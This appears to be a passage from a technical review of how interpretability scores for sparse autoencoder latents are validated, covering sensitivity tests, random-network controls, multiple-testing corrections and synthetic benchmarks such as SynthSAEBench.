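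Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test directly for cases where a latent fails to fire on relevant text. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate the latent and have it write ten new ones with the same properties, without first producing an explanation. Sensitivity is the share of new passages on which the latent fires.

The study tested an SAE with about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. It sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, excluding those that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut. Most of these had good sensitivity, and sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with auto-interpretability. Among the 1,347 latents with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

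The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared 62 of the missed ones with the originals without knowing their source. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for genuine activating passages, and only one unrelated. Some misses were therefore due to poor passages, but most were real failures of the latent to activate. The 6% applies only to the fifth of the sample that passed the filters, which probably favoured simpler latents.

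One cause of low sensitivity is the incentive described for the "L" and "lion" latents, where a general latent doesn't activate because a more specific one does. Low sensitivity matters most to someone using a latent as an alarm. A clear "harmful request" latent with low sensitivity would produce believable alarms but miss many harmful requests.

### Blind spots the two networks may share

A second network can make the same mistake as the people it replaces. The ten Quora questions about songs misled readers of BERT's neuron 221. Almost any network would embed these questions close together, and a language model would probably also explain them as "questions about songs", so an embedding score or a quick explanation would support the same misreading. In a related failure, some of these scores also come out above chance for networks with random weights.

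The second network can also lack a concept that the first network has. A general image network may barely distinguish two skin lesions that a dermatologist would separate. Dreyer and colleagues therefore used a version of CLIP trained on skin images when they examined a melanoma detector. No such specialized network exists for a concept that only AlphaZero has learned, so a low score there would show the limits of the second network.

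Similarity of meaning can also differ from what matters to the model. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish, which a second network may treat as one concept, although a classifier that has to tell the animals apart may need two. A second network may also separate inputs that the model groups together, as with latents for spelling. Passages containing words that begin with "Tor" have little in common in meaning, so an embedding score would rate a latent for those words poorly even if it fires with perfect consistency.

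Pach and colleagues scored units of a large CLIP model with both DINOv2 and a smaller CLIP model. The two scores matched people's choices about equally well, so there was no sign that scores are less reliable when both networks belong to the same family. This check is only partial, because the people in the study compared only how similar the images looked, and a fault that both networks share with human vision would not show up.

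Paulo and Belrose's results provide another check. On the intruder test, the four larger language models showed no clear tendency to agree with each other more than with people, at least on these 56 latents. Agreement averaged 0.88 among the models and 0.81 between models and people. This gap might reflect habits that the models share and people don't, but it could also come from noise in the human accuracies, which were based on 10 to 20 trials per latent instead of 100. Correcting for this noise raises both averages to about 0.9, assuming 15 human trials per latent and true accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.25.

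### Training an extractor to raise the score

Zimmermann and colleagues begin their paper by remarking that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and suggest a version of their score that could guide training directly. They also warn that developers might produce networks that score very well even though people still can't follow what happens inside them.

Choosing an extractor's settings by its score is a mild form of the same thing, and Pach and colleagues' results show where it can lead. They varied the number of latents that an SAE could use for each image:

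| Active latents per image | Average monosemanticity score | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 75% |

The score is highest with one latent per image, but that setting loses more than two thirds of the variance. Pach and colleagues chose 20 latents per image as a compromise.

An extractor can also raise a similarity score by making its latents narrower. Replacing a latent for dogs with one for golden retrievers on grass makes the examples more alike, and a latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. The best latent in each of Pach and colleagues' widest SAEs scored 1.00 at every layer they tested, though they don't report how many images activated it. Tian and colleagues found a corresponding drawback in text. Average sensitivity fell with width across seven types of SAE, although earlier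 work had reported that wider SAEs have more interpretable latents.

If a developer trains for a score, its earlier correlation with human ratings may not hold afterwards, as with the topic models that Hoyle and colleagues had selected for high NPMI. The developer would need new human ratings of the resulting latents, including ones that people would probably reject as well as those with the best scores. Scoring the latents with a different second network can provide a first check without new ratings. Tian and colleagues' measure is also useful, because a latent that becomes clearer by ignoring most examples of its concept should lose sensitivity as its score rises.

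## Comparison with random controls

A latent's examples can look alike, and a language model can explain them well, even if the network has learned nothing. Researchers therefore recompute the score with the learning removed. If it stays just as high, the score is not evidence of learned structure, even if it agrees closely with human ratings. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) puts the principle as a question: if the proposed mechanism were absent, how likely would the method be to reveal that?

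In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for many ways of interpreting neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, which have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

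### What to randomise

Extracting a concept involves a network, an extractor and the activations that pass between them. A researcher can replace any of the three with something random.

| What is random | What stays real | What a high score then means |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | The inputs and the training of the extractor | The score does not depend on what the network learned |
| The extractor's weights | The inputs and the trained network | The score does not depend on what the extractor learned |
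| The activations | The scoring procedure | The procedure produces high scores by itself |

The BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues contained two such controls. Human annotators rarely found patterns in randomly drawn sentences, so they did not see patterns everywhere. They found patterns about as often in sentences that strongly activated random directions as in those that strongly activated neurons, so the patterns did not depend on choosing a neuron. But both controls used the trained BERT, so they can't show whether the patterns depend on training.

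*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained version of the network, or rotating the activations at random. A rotation mixes the neurons but preserves every distance between activations. It is therefore a useful control for a claim about single neurons but not for a silhouette score, which it would leave unchanged.

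### Interpretable latents in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
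- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the trained output weights;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs.

A language model then explained 100 latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test on them. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on explained variance. Auto-interpretability separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear difference. The test therefore failed most clearly on the larger models, where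 checking latents by hand is least practical.

Some of the similarity may come from how the weights were randomised. The model as it was before training resembled the trained model less than the re-randomised models did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights, which is a result of training.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that differed between trained and random models. They took the passages that most strongly activate a latent and computed the share *p*ₜ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token *t*. The entropy of these shares is

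$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "taxi" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread equally over "taxi", "cab", "bus" and "tram" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

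High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the noise control had the highest entropy of all. A latent with low entropy can still be useful. One that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers has an entropy of 0, yet the network must use the context to produce it. Heap and colleagues present the measure as a first attempt, and it makes most sense alongside an interpretability score.

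### What a random network preserves

A random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few features out of a large set, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions, *z* contains their mostly zero strengths, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The result is still a sum of the same few features with the same strengths. Only their directions have changed, from the columns of *D* to those of *WD*. An SAE can search for the new directions as easily as for the old ones.

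Something similar probably happens in a random language model. Every occurrence of "taxi" starts from the same embedding, so it tends to produce similar activations in later layers. An SAE can learn a latent for these activations, and another language model will correctly explain that latent as "the word taxi". The noise control supports this account. Apart from the ordinary model, it was the only version with fully trained weights, yet it scored near chance because its tokens had no consistent embeddings.

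Random networks may even make structure in their input easier to find. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs needed fewer active latents to describe the output as well as they described the original vectors. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's structure or adding to it matters more in random language models.

A latent for "taxi" in a random model is therefore present in the activations and understandable to people, and a high auto-interpretability score for it is accurate. But the control shows that a high score is not enough to conclude that the network has learned the concept. That conclusion is safer when the concept is not already visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing language models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest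 that rare items in language, such as a particular word, tend to have meanings of their own, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear as a rare item in the record of moves.

Stability does fall when the network's learning is removed, as Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2 showed.

### Extractors with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the extractor. Besides an experiment on synthetic data, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions:

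- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- A *frozen encoder* has random weights that determine what each latent responds to, so only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

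The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the full SAE. On probing, which measures how accurately a single latent identifies a labelled concept such as a profession, the restricted SAE scored 0.69 and the full SAE 0.72. On causal editing, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the full SAE 0.72. For example, the causal editing test transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in, but still gives French as the language spoken there.

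The best restricted version was not the same on every test. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder came close on probing but did poorly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. A probing score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing also scores around 0.5, and one that disturbs the other facts can score lower. On Llama, a restricted SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.49 on editing. The full SAEs on Llama and on a later layer of Gemma scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps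 there mainly show that none of the SAEs could edit well.

The frozen decoder does well because auto-interpretability and probing depend only on when a latent fires, which a frozen-decoder SAE still learns. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this with altered versions of an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and another had entirely random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

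| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the directions did not change the probing or auto-interpretability scores but ruined causal editing. A control is therefore informative only if it randomises the part of the extractor that the score depends on. With all weights random, every score fell by far more than the noise between repeated evaluations. This result of Chanin's limits what one can conclude from the results of Korznikov and colleagues, since the scores do fall when no part of the SAE has been trained. Even so, without a comparison, the random SAE's auto-interpretability score of 0.69 could be mistaken for a fairly good result.

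The soft-frozen decoder raises a different problem because it can still learn within limits. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to about 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has almost no chance of lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting directions, so no latent can align with it completely. But a latent that starts at right angles to the concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, and the encoder can learn to activate that latent on the right tokens.

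Letting the random directions move slightly seems to help. The causal editing score was 0.56 when the directions were fixed, 0.68 when they could turn by 18 degrees, and 0.73 when they could turn by 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that ordinary SAEs also achieve most of their performance while close to their random starting point. In one full SAE, explained variance had reached 0.82 after a tenth of the training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while many directions still had a similarity of about 0.8 to their starting directions.

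Saying that the restricted versions "match" the full one also overstates many of the results. With three seeds per SAE, the full version did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The advantage is usually real but small. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned good directions, since random ones reach 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap for each test.

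Such a comparison can also show where a good score comes from. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) trained SAEs on vectors computed from satellite images, each describing a 10-metre square of land. It compared the latents with published maps of forest, water, cropland and other land types, sorted into 20 groups. In one of the two datasets, 88% of latents corresponded to at most one group, while the typical dimension of the original vectors corresponded to 12. The latents of an SAE with a frozen random decoder also corresponded to few groups, so Benson and colleagues attribute this property to sparsity. Learning the decoder's directions did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random decoder did.

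### Which image scores respond to training

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, applied several scores to trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations. The SAEs took as input CLIP's activations for photographs of birds (CUB) and everyday scenes (COCO).

| Score | What it measures | Separates trained from untrained SAEs? |
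|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | How similar the images that activate a latent are | Barely, on both collections |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | How well a predictor can link latents to labelled attributes | Only on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbours once the SAE has encoded them | No, the untrained SAE scores higher |
| Matching score | Whether latents fire on the images that people labelled with an attribute | Yes, on both collections |

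Klotz and colleagues introduced the matching score themselves, along with a score based on edited images that also passed. For each labelled attribute, such as a striped breast or the presence of an umbrella, the matching score uses the latent, or the group of up to three latents, that agrees best with the labels. It measures agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute) with recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent):

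$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The labels probably help because they specify the concept in advance. Images that activate a random latent can resemble each other in some way, as the sentences from random directions in BERT did, and any resemblance raises MS. To score well on "striped breast", a latent must fire on most birds that have one and on few others, which a random latent rarely does. An untrained TopK SAE also has as few active latents per image as a trained one, so any increase in MS from firing rarely applies to both. CKNNA probably fails because a random encoding roughly preserves the distances between images, while training can change them for good reasons.

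However, human labels don't guarantee success. FMS uses them, and it failed on the birds. Benson and colleagues' count of land types relies on maps made by people, yet it didn't separate learned from random directions. Most of their latents corresponded to no land type, and the count treats these as no worse than latents that correspond to a single type. The controls also differ in difficulty, because Benson and colleagues paired a random decoder with a trained encoder, while Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues also point out that MS was designed to score single latents, not a whole SAE by its average.

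### Better matches by chance in larger dictionaries

The matching score has its own weakness because it takes the best match from all the latents, and the more latents there are, the better that match will be by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the number of latents increased from 128 to 4,096.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs have an attribute, and each latent fires on 100 photographs at random. On average, 10 of those will have the attribute, so a typical latent has an F1 of 0.10. The best of several random latents does better:

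| Random latents to choose from | Average F1 of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0.21 |
| 131,072 | 0.24 |

Rare attributes make the problem worse. If only 10 photographs have the attribute and each latent fires on 10, a single random latent scores 0.01 on average, but the best of 4,096 scores about 0.23 on average.

Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the matching score of an untrained SAE with the same number of latents:

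$$\Delta\text{Match} = \text{Match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Match}_{\text{untrained}}$$

Suppose a trained SAE with 4,096 latents scores 0.45 and one with 128 latents scores 0.43. The larger SAE seems better, but subtracting the baseline figures above leaves it with 0.24 and the smaller one with 0.25.

The subtraction can overcorrect. If a latent truly represents an attribute and matches it at 0.90, chance matches of 0.21 elsewhere in the SAE do not raise that score, so subtracting them penalises the larger SAE unfairly. An alternative is to compare each attribute's best match with its best match in each of, say, 99 untrained SAEs of the same size, and accept the match only if it beats at least 95 of them. This accounts for the SAE's size without changing the score.

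An untrained SAE receives activations from a trained CLIP model, so some of its latents will reflect what CLIP has learned, and its score is not due to chance alone. Subtracting that score from a trained SAE's score shows what training the SAE added, which is less than all the real structure in the trained SAE's latents.

### From a significant difference to a meaningful concept

A significance test computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. TCAV, the importance score that ACE uses, includes such a test. To find a concept's direction, TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate activations of the concept's examples from activations of random images. Researchers repeat this with many sets of random images, and each set gives a direction and a score. They then do the same with random images in place of the concept's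 examples, and use a t-test to check whether the two groups of scores differ.

The comparison is necessary because a random direction can also get a high TCAV score. The score is the fraction of photographs whose class score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. If only one linear step separates the layer from the output, such a move changes the class score in the same way for every photograph, so any direction scores 0 or 1. A random direction then has about an even chance of scoring 1, and only repeating the test with new random directions shows that the result is inconsistent.

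The researcher chooses the number of repetitions, though, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose a concept averages 0.52 and random directions average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. With 20 runs each, the t-statistic is 0.6, far from significant. With 500 runs each, it is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002, although the concept is no more important than before.

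Tests on single neurons have the same limitation. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) used an algorithm to label 64 neurons of a scene classifier, then searched the web for images of each label. For 32 neurons, at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. They then ran a Mann-Whitney test on held-out images. This test ranks all images by activation and checks whether those showing the label rank higher than the others. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level for 29 of the 32 neurons.

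At the 0.05 level, 32 meaningless labels would produce 1.6 significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 here. Sen Sarma and colleagues don't mention a correction, but most of their results would remain significant after one, since 26 neurons have p-values below the stricter level.

With millions of candidates, the correction is essential. Testing five million meaningless latents at 0.05 would produce about 250,000 significant ones. Bonferroni would avoid nearly all of these but would also reject many good latents. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which

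$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the acceptable share, and passes the *k* smallest. If 2,000 of 10,000 latents pass with *q* at 0.05, the cut-off is 0.01, compared with 0.000005 under Bonferroni.

Neither correction helps with a difference that is real but uninformative. Sen Sarma and colleagues' "fence" neuron easily passes the test (p = 0.0006) because it responded to all the fence images, but it also responded to 79% of the images for other labels. If about 3% of all images (one in 32) show a fence, only about 4% of the images that activate the neuron will show one. The "crosswalk" neuron responded to 95% of its own images and 23% of the others, so if crosswalks are equally common, about 12% of the images that activate it will show one. Both results are significant, but anyone who inferred a fence or a crosswalk from a single activation would usually be wrong.

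A test against chance also can't show that the network learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. Some of the main directions in its activations correlated significantly with the sentiment of the reviews. Those correlations were weak, and a correction for multiple tests would probably remove them. But a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, probably because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations. That effect is real, so no correction for multiple tests should remove it. The right comparison is with other randomised networks. The paper reports that, for classifiers of this kind, this comparison eliminates some apparent discoveries and makes others much smaller.

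Even a neuron that passes both comparisons can have the wrong name. The images that Sen Sarma and colleagues compared with fences mostly showed things without bars, such as sinks and snowy mountains, so a neuron that responds to any row of vertical bars would pass as a fence neuron. A comparison with radiators and banisters would be harder to pass. Similarly, Laina and colleagues' participants found it harder to tell a cluster from its nearest neighbour than from random photographs.

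## Tests on synthetic data with known concepts

Random controls can show that a score comes out high without any learning, but not that a higher score means better concepts, because nobody knows which features a real network represents. Researchers can instead plant known features in artificial activations, as Song and colleagues did to study stability, and compare an SAE's latents with them. With several SAEs of different quality, they can also check whether a metric gives higher scores to those that recovered more of the planted features.

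### Planting features and scoring recovery

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generates artificial activations from 100 random directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of five randomly chosen directions, each multiplied by a positive strength, plus a constant offset.

In real text, some features occur far more often than others, and many occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is

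$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ is its strength, and *b* is a fixed offset. Most strengths are zero, and on average 34 features fire at once. A few features fire often and most fire rarely. To make some of them fire together, the generator draws a correlated random number for every feature and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. About two thirds of the features also form family trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent "dog" does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time.

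One measure of recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is calculated the same way as PW-MCC, except that the planted directions replace the second training run. The other is each latent's F1 score as a detector for the planted feature it matches best.

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still learn the wrong features. Suppose a parent feature points along (1,0) and its child along (0,1), both with strength 1, and the child fires only when the parent does, half of the time. The activations are then (1,0) and (1,1). An SAE with one latent along each axis reconstructs them perfectly with 1.5 active latents on average. An SAE with latents along (1,0) and the diagonal also does so, with only one active latent each time, so it has a lower training loss despite having the wrong features. Its MCC is only 0.85, because the diagonal has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with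 the child's direction. Its parent latent is inactive for half of the parent's occurrences, so that latent's F1 is 0.67.

### Good reconstruction with few of the right features

Korznikov and colleagues, who compared SAEs with frozen baselines on real activations, also ran an experiment with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, to match the data. For each planted feature, they measured its similarity to the closest latent.

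They compared TopK SAEs with BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of activations, so the number per activation can vary. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct each activation from only the first part of their list of latents, which tends to put general features first.

In the simpler setting, all planted features fired equally often. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of latents used for each activation, which leaves training less freedom to find other solutions.

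In the more realistic setting, the most common features fired about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

These percentages look less alarming when features are weighted by how often they fire. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 43% of features produce about 99% of firings, so TopK may have missed only very rare features, though a rare feature can still matter. The most common 9% produce about 59% of firings and a similar share of the variance, so even a perfect account of them would fall short of the 71% of variance that the other three types explained. The rest of that 71% must come from latents that match no planted feature well.

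SynthSAEBench shows that reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the unexplained part of the activation. These SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five types in the study but poor MCC and F1. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, explained variance fell for the other types but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its recovery fell. With more overlap, a wrong latent is more likely to fit the unexplained part of the activation.

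Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, recovered the known features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Their highest average F1 was about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

The type of SAE that recovers the most features differs between studies. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench and found that TopK did best and Matryoshka worst, though they used other training settings and a different measure of recovery. In one test in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), with 12,000 planted features, the older ReLU type scored 0.55 for recovery and TopK only 0.05, although they explained similar shares of the variance (44% and 41%). Matching Pursuit explained the most variance (47%) but scored only 0.01. The ranking of SAE types thus depends on the data and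 the training, but in all three studies explained variance was a poor guide to recovery.

### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Planted features can also test the metrics themselves. Chanin did this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. A good metric, in Chanin's view, should meet five requirements:

- it gives higher scores to SAEs that are closer to the planted truth;
- its scores rise during training;
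- they barely change when someone repeats the evaluation with another seed;
- differences between SAEs are larger than the metric's own noise;
- the ranking stays the same under settings that should be interchangeable.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so Chanin repeated the evaluations on fixed SAEs, followed other SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B, and trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench to compare their scores with the ground truth.

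Most of the metrics need labels or known facts, so the audit covers more than label-free criteria:

| Metric | What it measures | Needs labels or known facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents identify an attribute, such as a profession | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few latents harms the classifier for one profession more than those for others | Yes |
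| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading attribute | Yes |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves others alone | Yes |
| Auto-interpretability | How well an explanation predicts when a latent fires | No |

For SCR, a researcher might train a classifier to recognise doctors on data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the classifier can succeed by detecting gender. The researcher then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy the classifier regains on balanced data.

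On synthetic data, the generator supplies the labels, since it records which features are active. The table shows how the scores of the 35 SAEs correlated with the two measures of recovery:

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
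| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did fairly well. Chanin included combinations because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to separate features for the capital and lowercase letters. Across the reported numbers of latents, the correlation between probing scores and MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to learn. It ranged from −0.41 to 0.23 for features that were probably too rare to learn, so high probing scores on these features did not reliably indicate better SAEs.

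However, the metric can't separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features exceeded 99% for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric is also based only on when latents fire, while MCC measures their directions, so the correlation between the two depends on training having improved both parts of the SAE together.

SCR failed a more basic test. Chanin built an oracle whose 4,096 latents have the true directions and fire with the true strengths. With ten latents removed, SCR ranked this oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle represents the misleading attribute with only one or two latents, so removing ten also removes latents for other things, some of which the classifier may need. In a worse SAE, the attribute may be spread over all ten.

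### Scores that fall during training or change with the seed

On Gemma 2 2B, SCR and TPP scores often fell as training continued. TPP fell for all four SAEs when Chanin removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for two of the four even with ten removed, a standard setting. Chanin takes this as a clear sign of a bad metric. The synthetic experiments make that inference less certain, because training reduces the SAE's loss and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better concepts. But both metrics also did badly when tested against the known concepts in the synthetic data, and this objection doesn't apply to that test.

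Repeating an evaluation with a new seed changed sparse probing scores little but TPP scores a lot. With 50 latents removed, the average TPP score on one SAE was 0.094, and Chanin calculates that two SAEs' scores must differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably show which is better. For a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five, a difference of 0.008 is enough.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and scored them with 34 measures, counting different settings of a metric separately. For nine of these measures, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, each seed produced a different winner. But as Chanin acknowledges, this would happen for about 13 measures if the winners were all chosen at random. Stronger evidence is that the choice of design, as opposed to the seed or checkpoint, explained more than a fifth of the variance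 for only seven measures. Four of these measured reconstruction or something closely related, two were versions of sparse probing, and one came from RAVEL. Because Gemma's true concepts are unknown, it is hard to tell whether the other measures are too noisy or the four SAEs are about equally good.

A label-free score can distinguish SAEs very precisely and still rank the wrong one first. Among four deliberately different SAEs, differences in explained variance were about 14 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints, compared with 1.8 times for auto-interpretability. Yet explained variance ranks Matching Pursuit first on SynthSAEBench, even though Matching Pursuit recovers the known concepts poorly.

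### What planted features leave out

SynthSAEBench assumes that features are directions and that each activation is a sum of a few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test, because SAEs rely on the same assumption. They argue that an SAE that fails where the assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. But an SAE that passes could still fail on a real model whose features have another form.

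Even a failure depends on the details of the synthetic data. An SAE's encoder detects a feature by measuring how far the activation extends in that feature's direction, and other active features add noise because their directions overlap with it. The standard deviation of this noise is about 0.44 times a typical feature's strength in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, and 0.2 times in SynthSAEBench. Nobody knows which is closer to a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in SynthSAEBench overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the number of features in such a model is unknown.

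The result of auditing a metric can also change with the data. Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of SynthSAEBench with different firing rates or strengths. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 on one variant to −0.10 on another. But each variant had only five trained SAEs. A rank correlation between five pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of this range could be due to chance.

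Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, planted concepts as clusters of points in a plane rather than as directions. A straight line could separate some clusters from all the others, but not those closer to the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents, which fire on one side of a straight boundary, reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. An SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed, whose latents respond to distance, reached 1 on both. The same SAE can therefore score well or badly depending on the shape of the planted concepts.

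Curved shapes are another problem for scoring. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* how the days of the week form a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 48 shapes in synthetic data, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained SAEs on sums of a few points from different shapes. A small group of latents described each whole shape well only when the SAEs had about four active latents. With more active latents, the SAEs spread each shape over many overlapping latents, and they found the same pattern in SAEs trained on Llama.

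If a latent represents part of a circle, MCC has no single correct direction to compare it with. Sparse probing's good result on SynthSAEBench is therefore evidence that the method works when concepts are sparse linear directions, but it doesn't show whether the method works when concepts are loops or curves.

Synthetic data can't test auto-interpretability, because a planted feature is a list of numbers with no text for a language model or a human rater to read or explain. Chanin also had to leave out RAVEL, because it requires a real language model whose answers can change.

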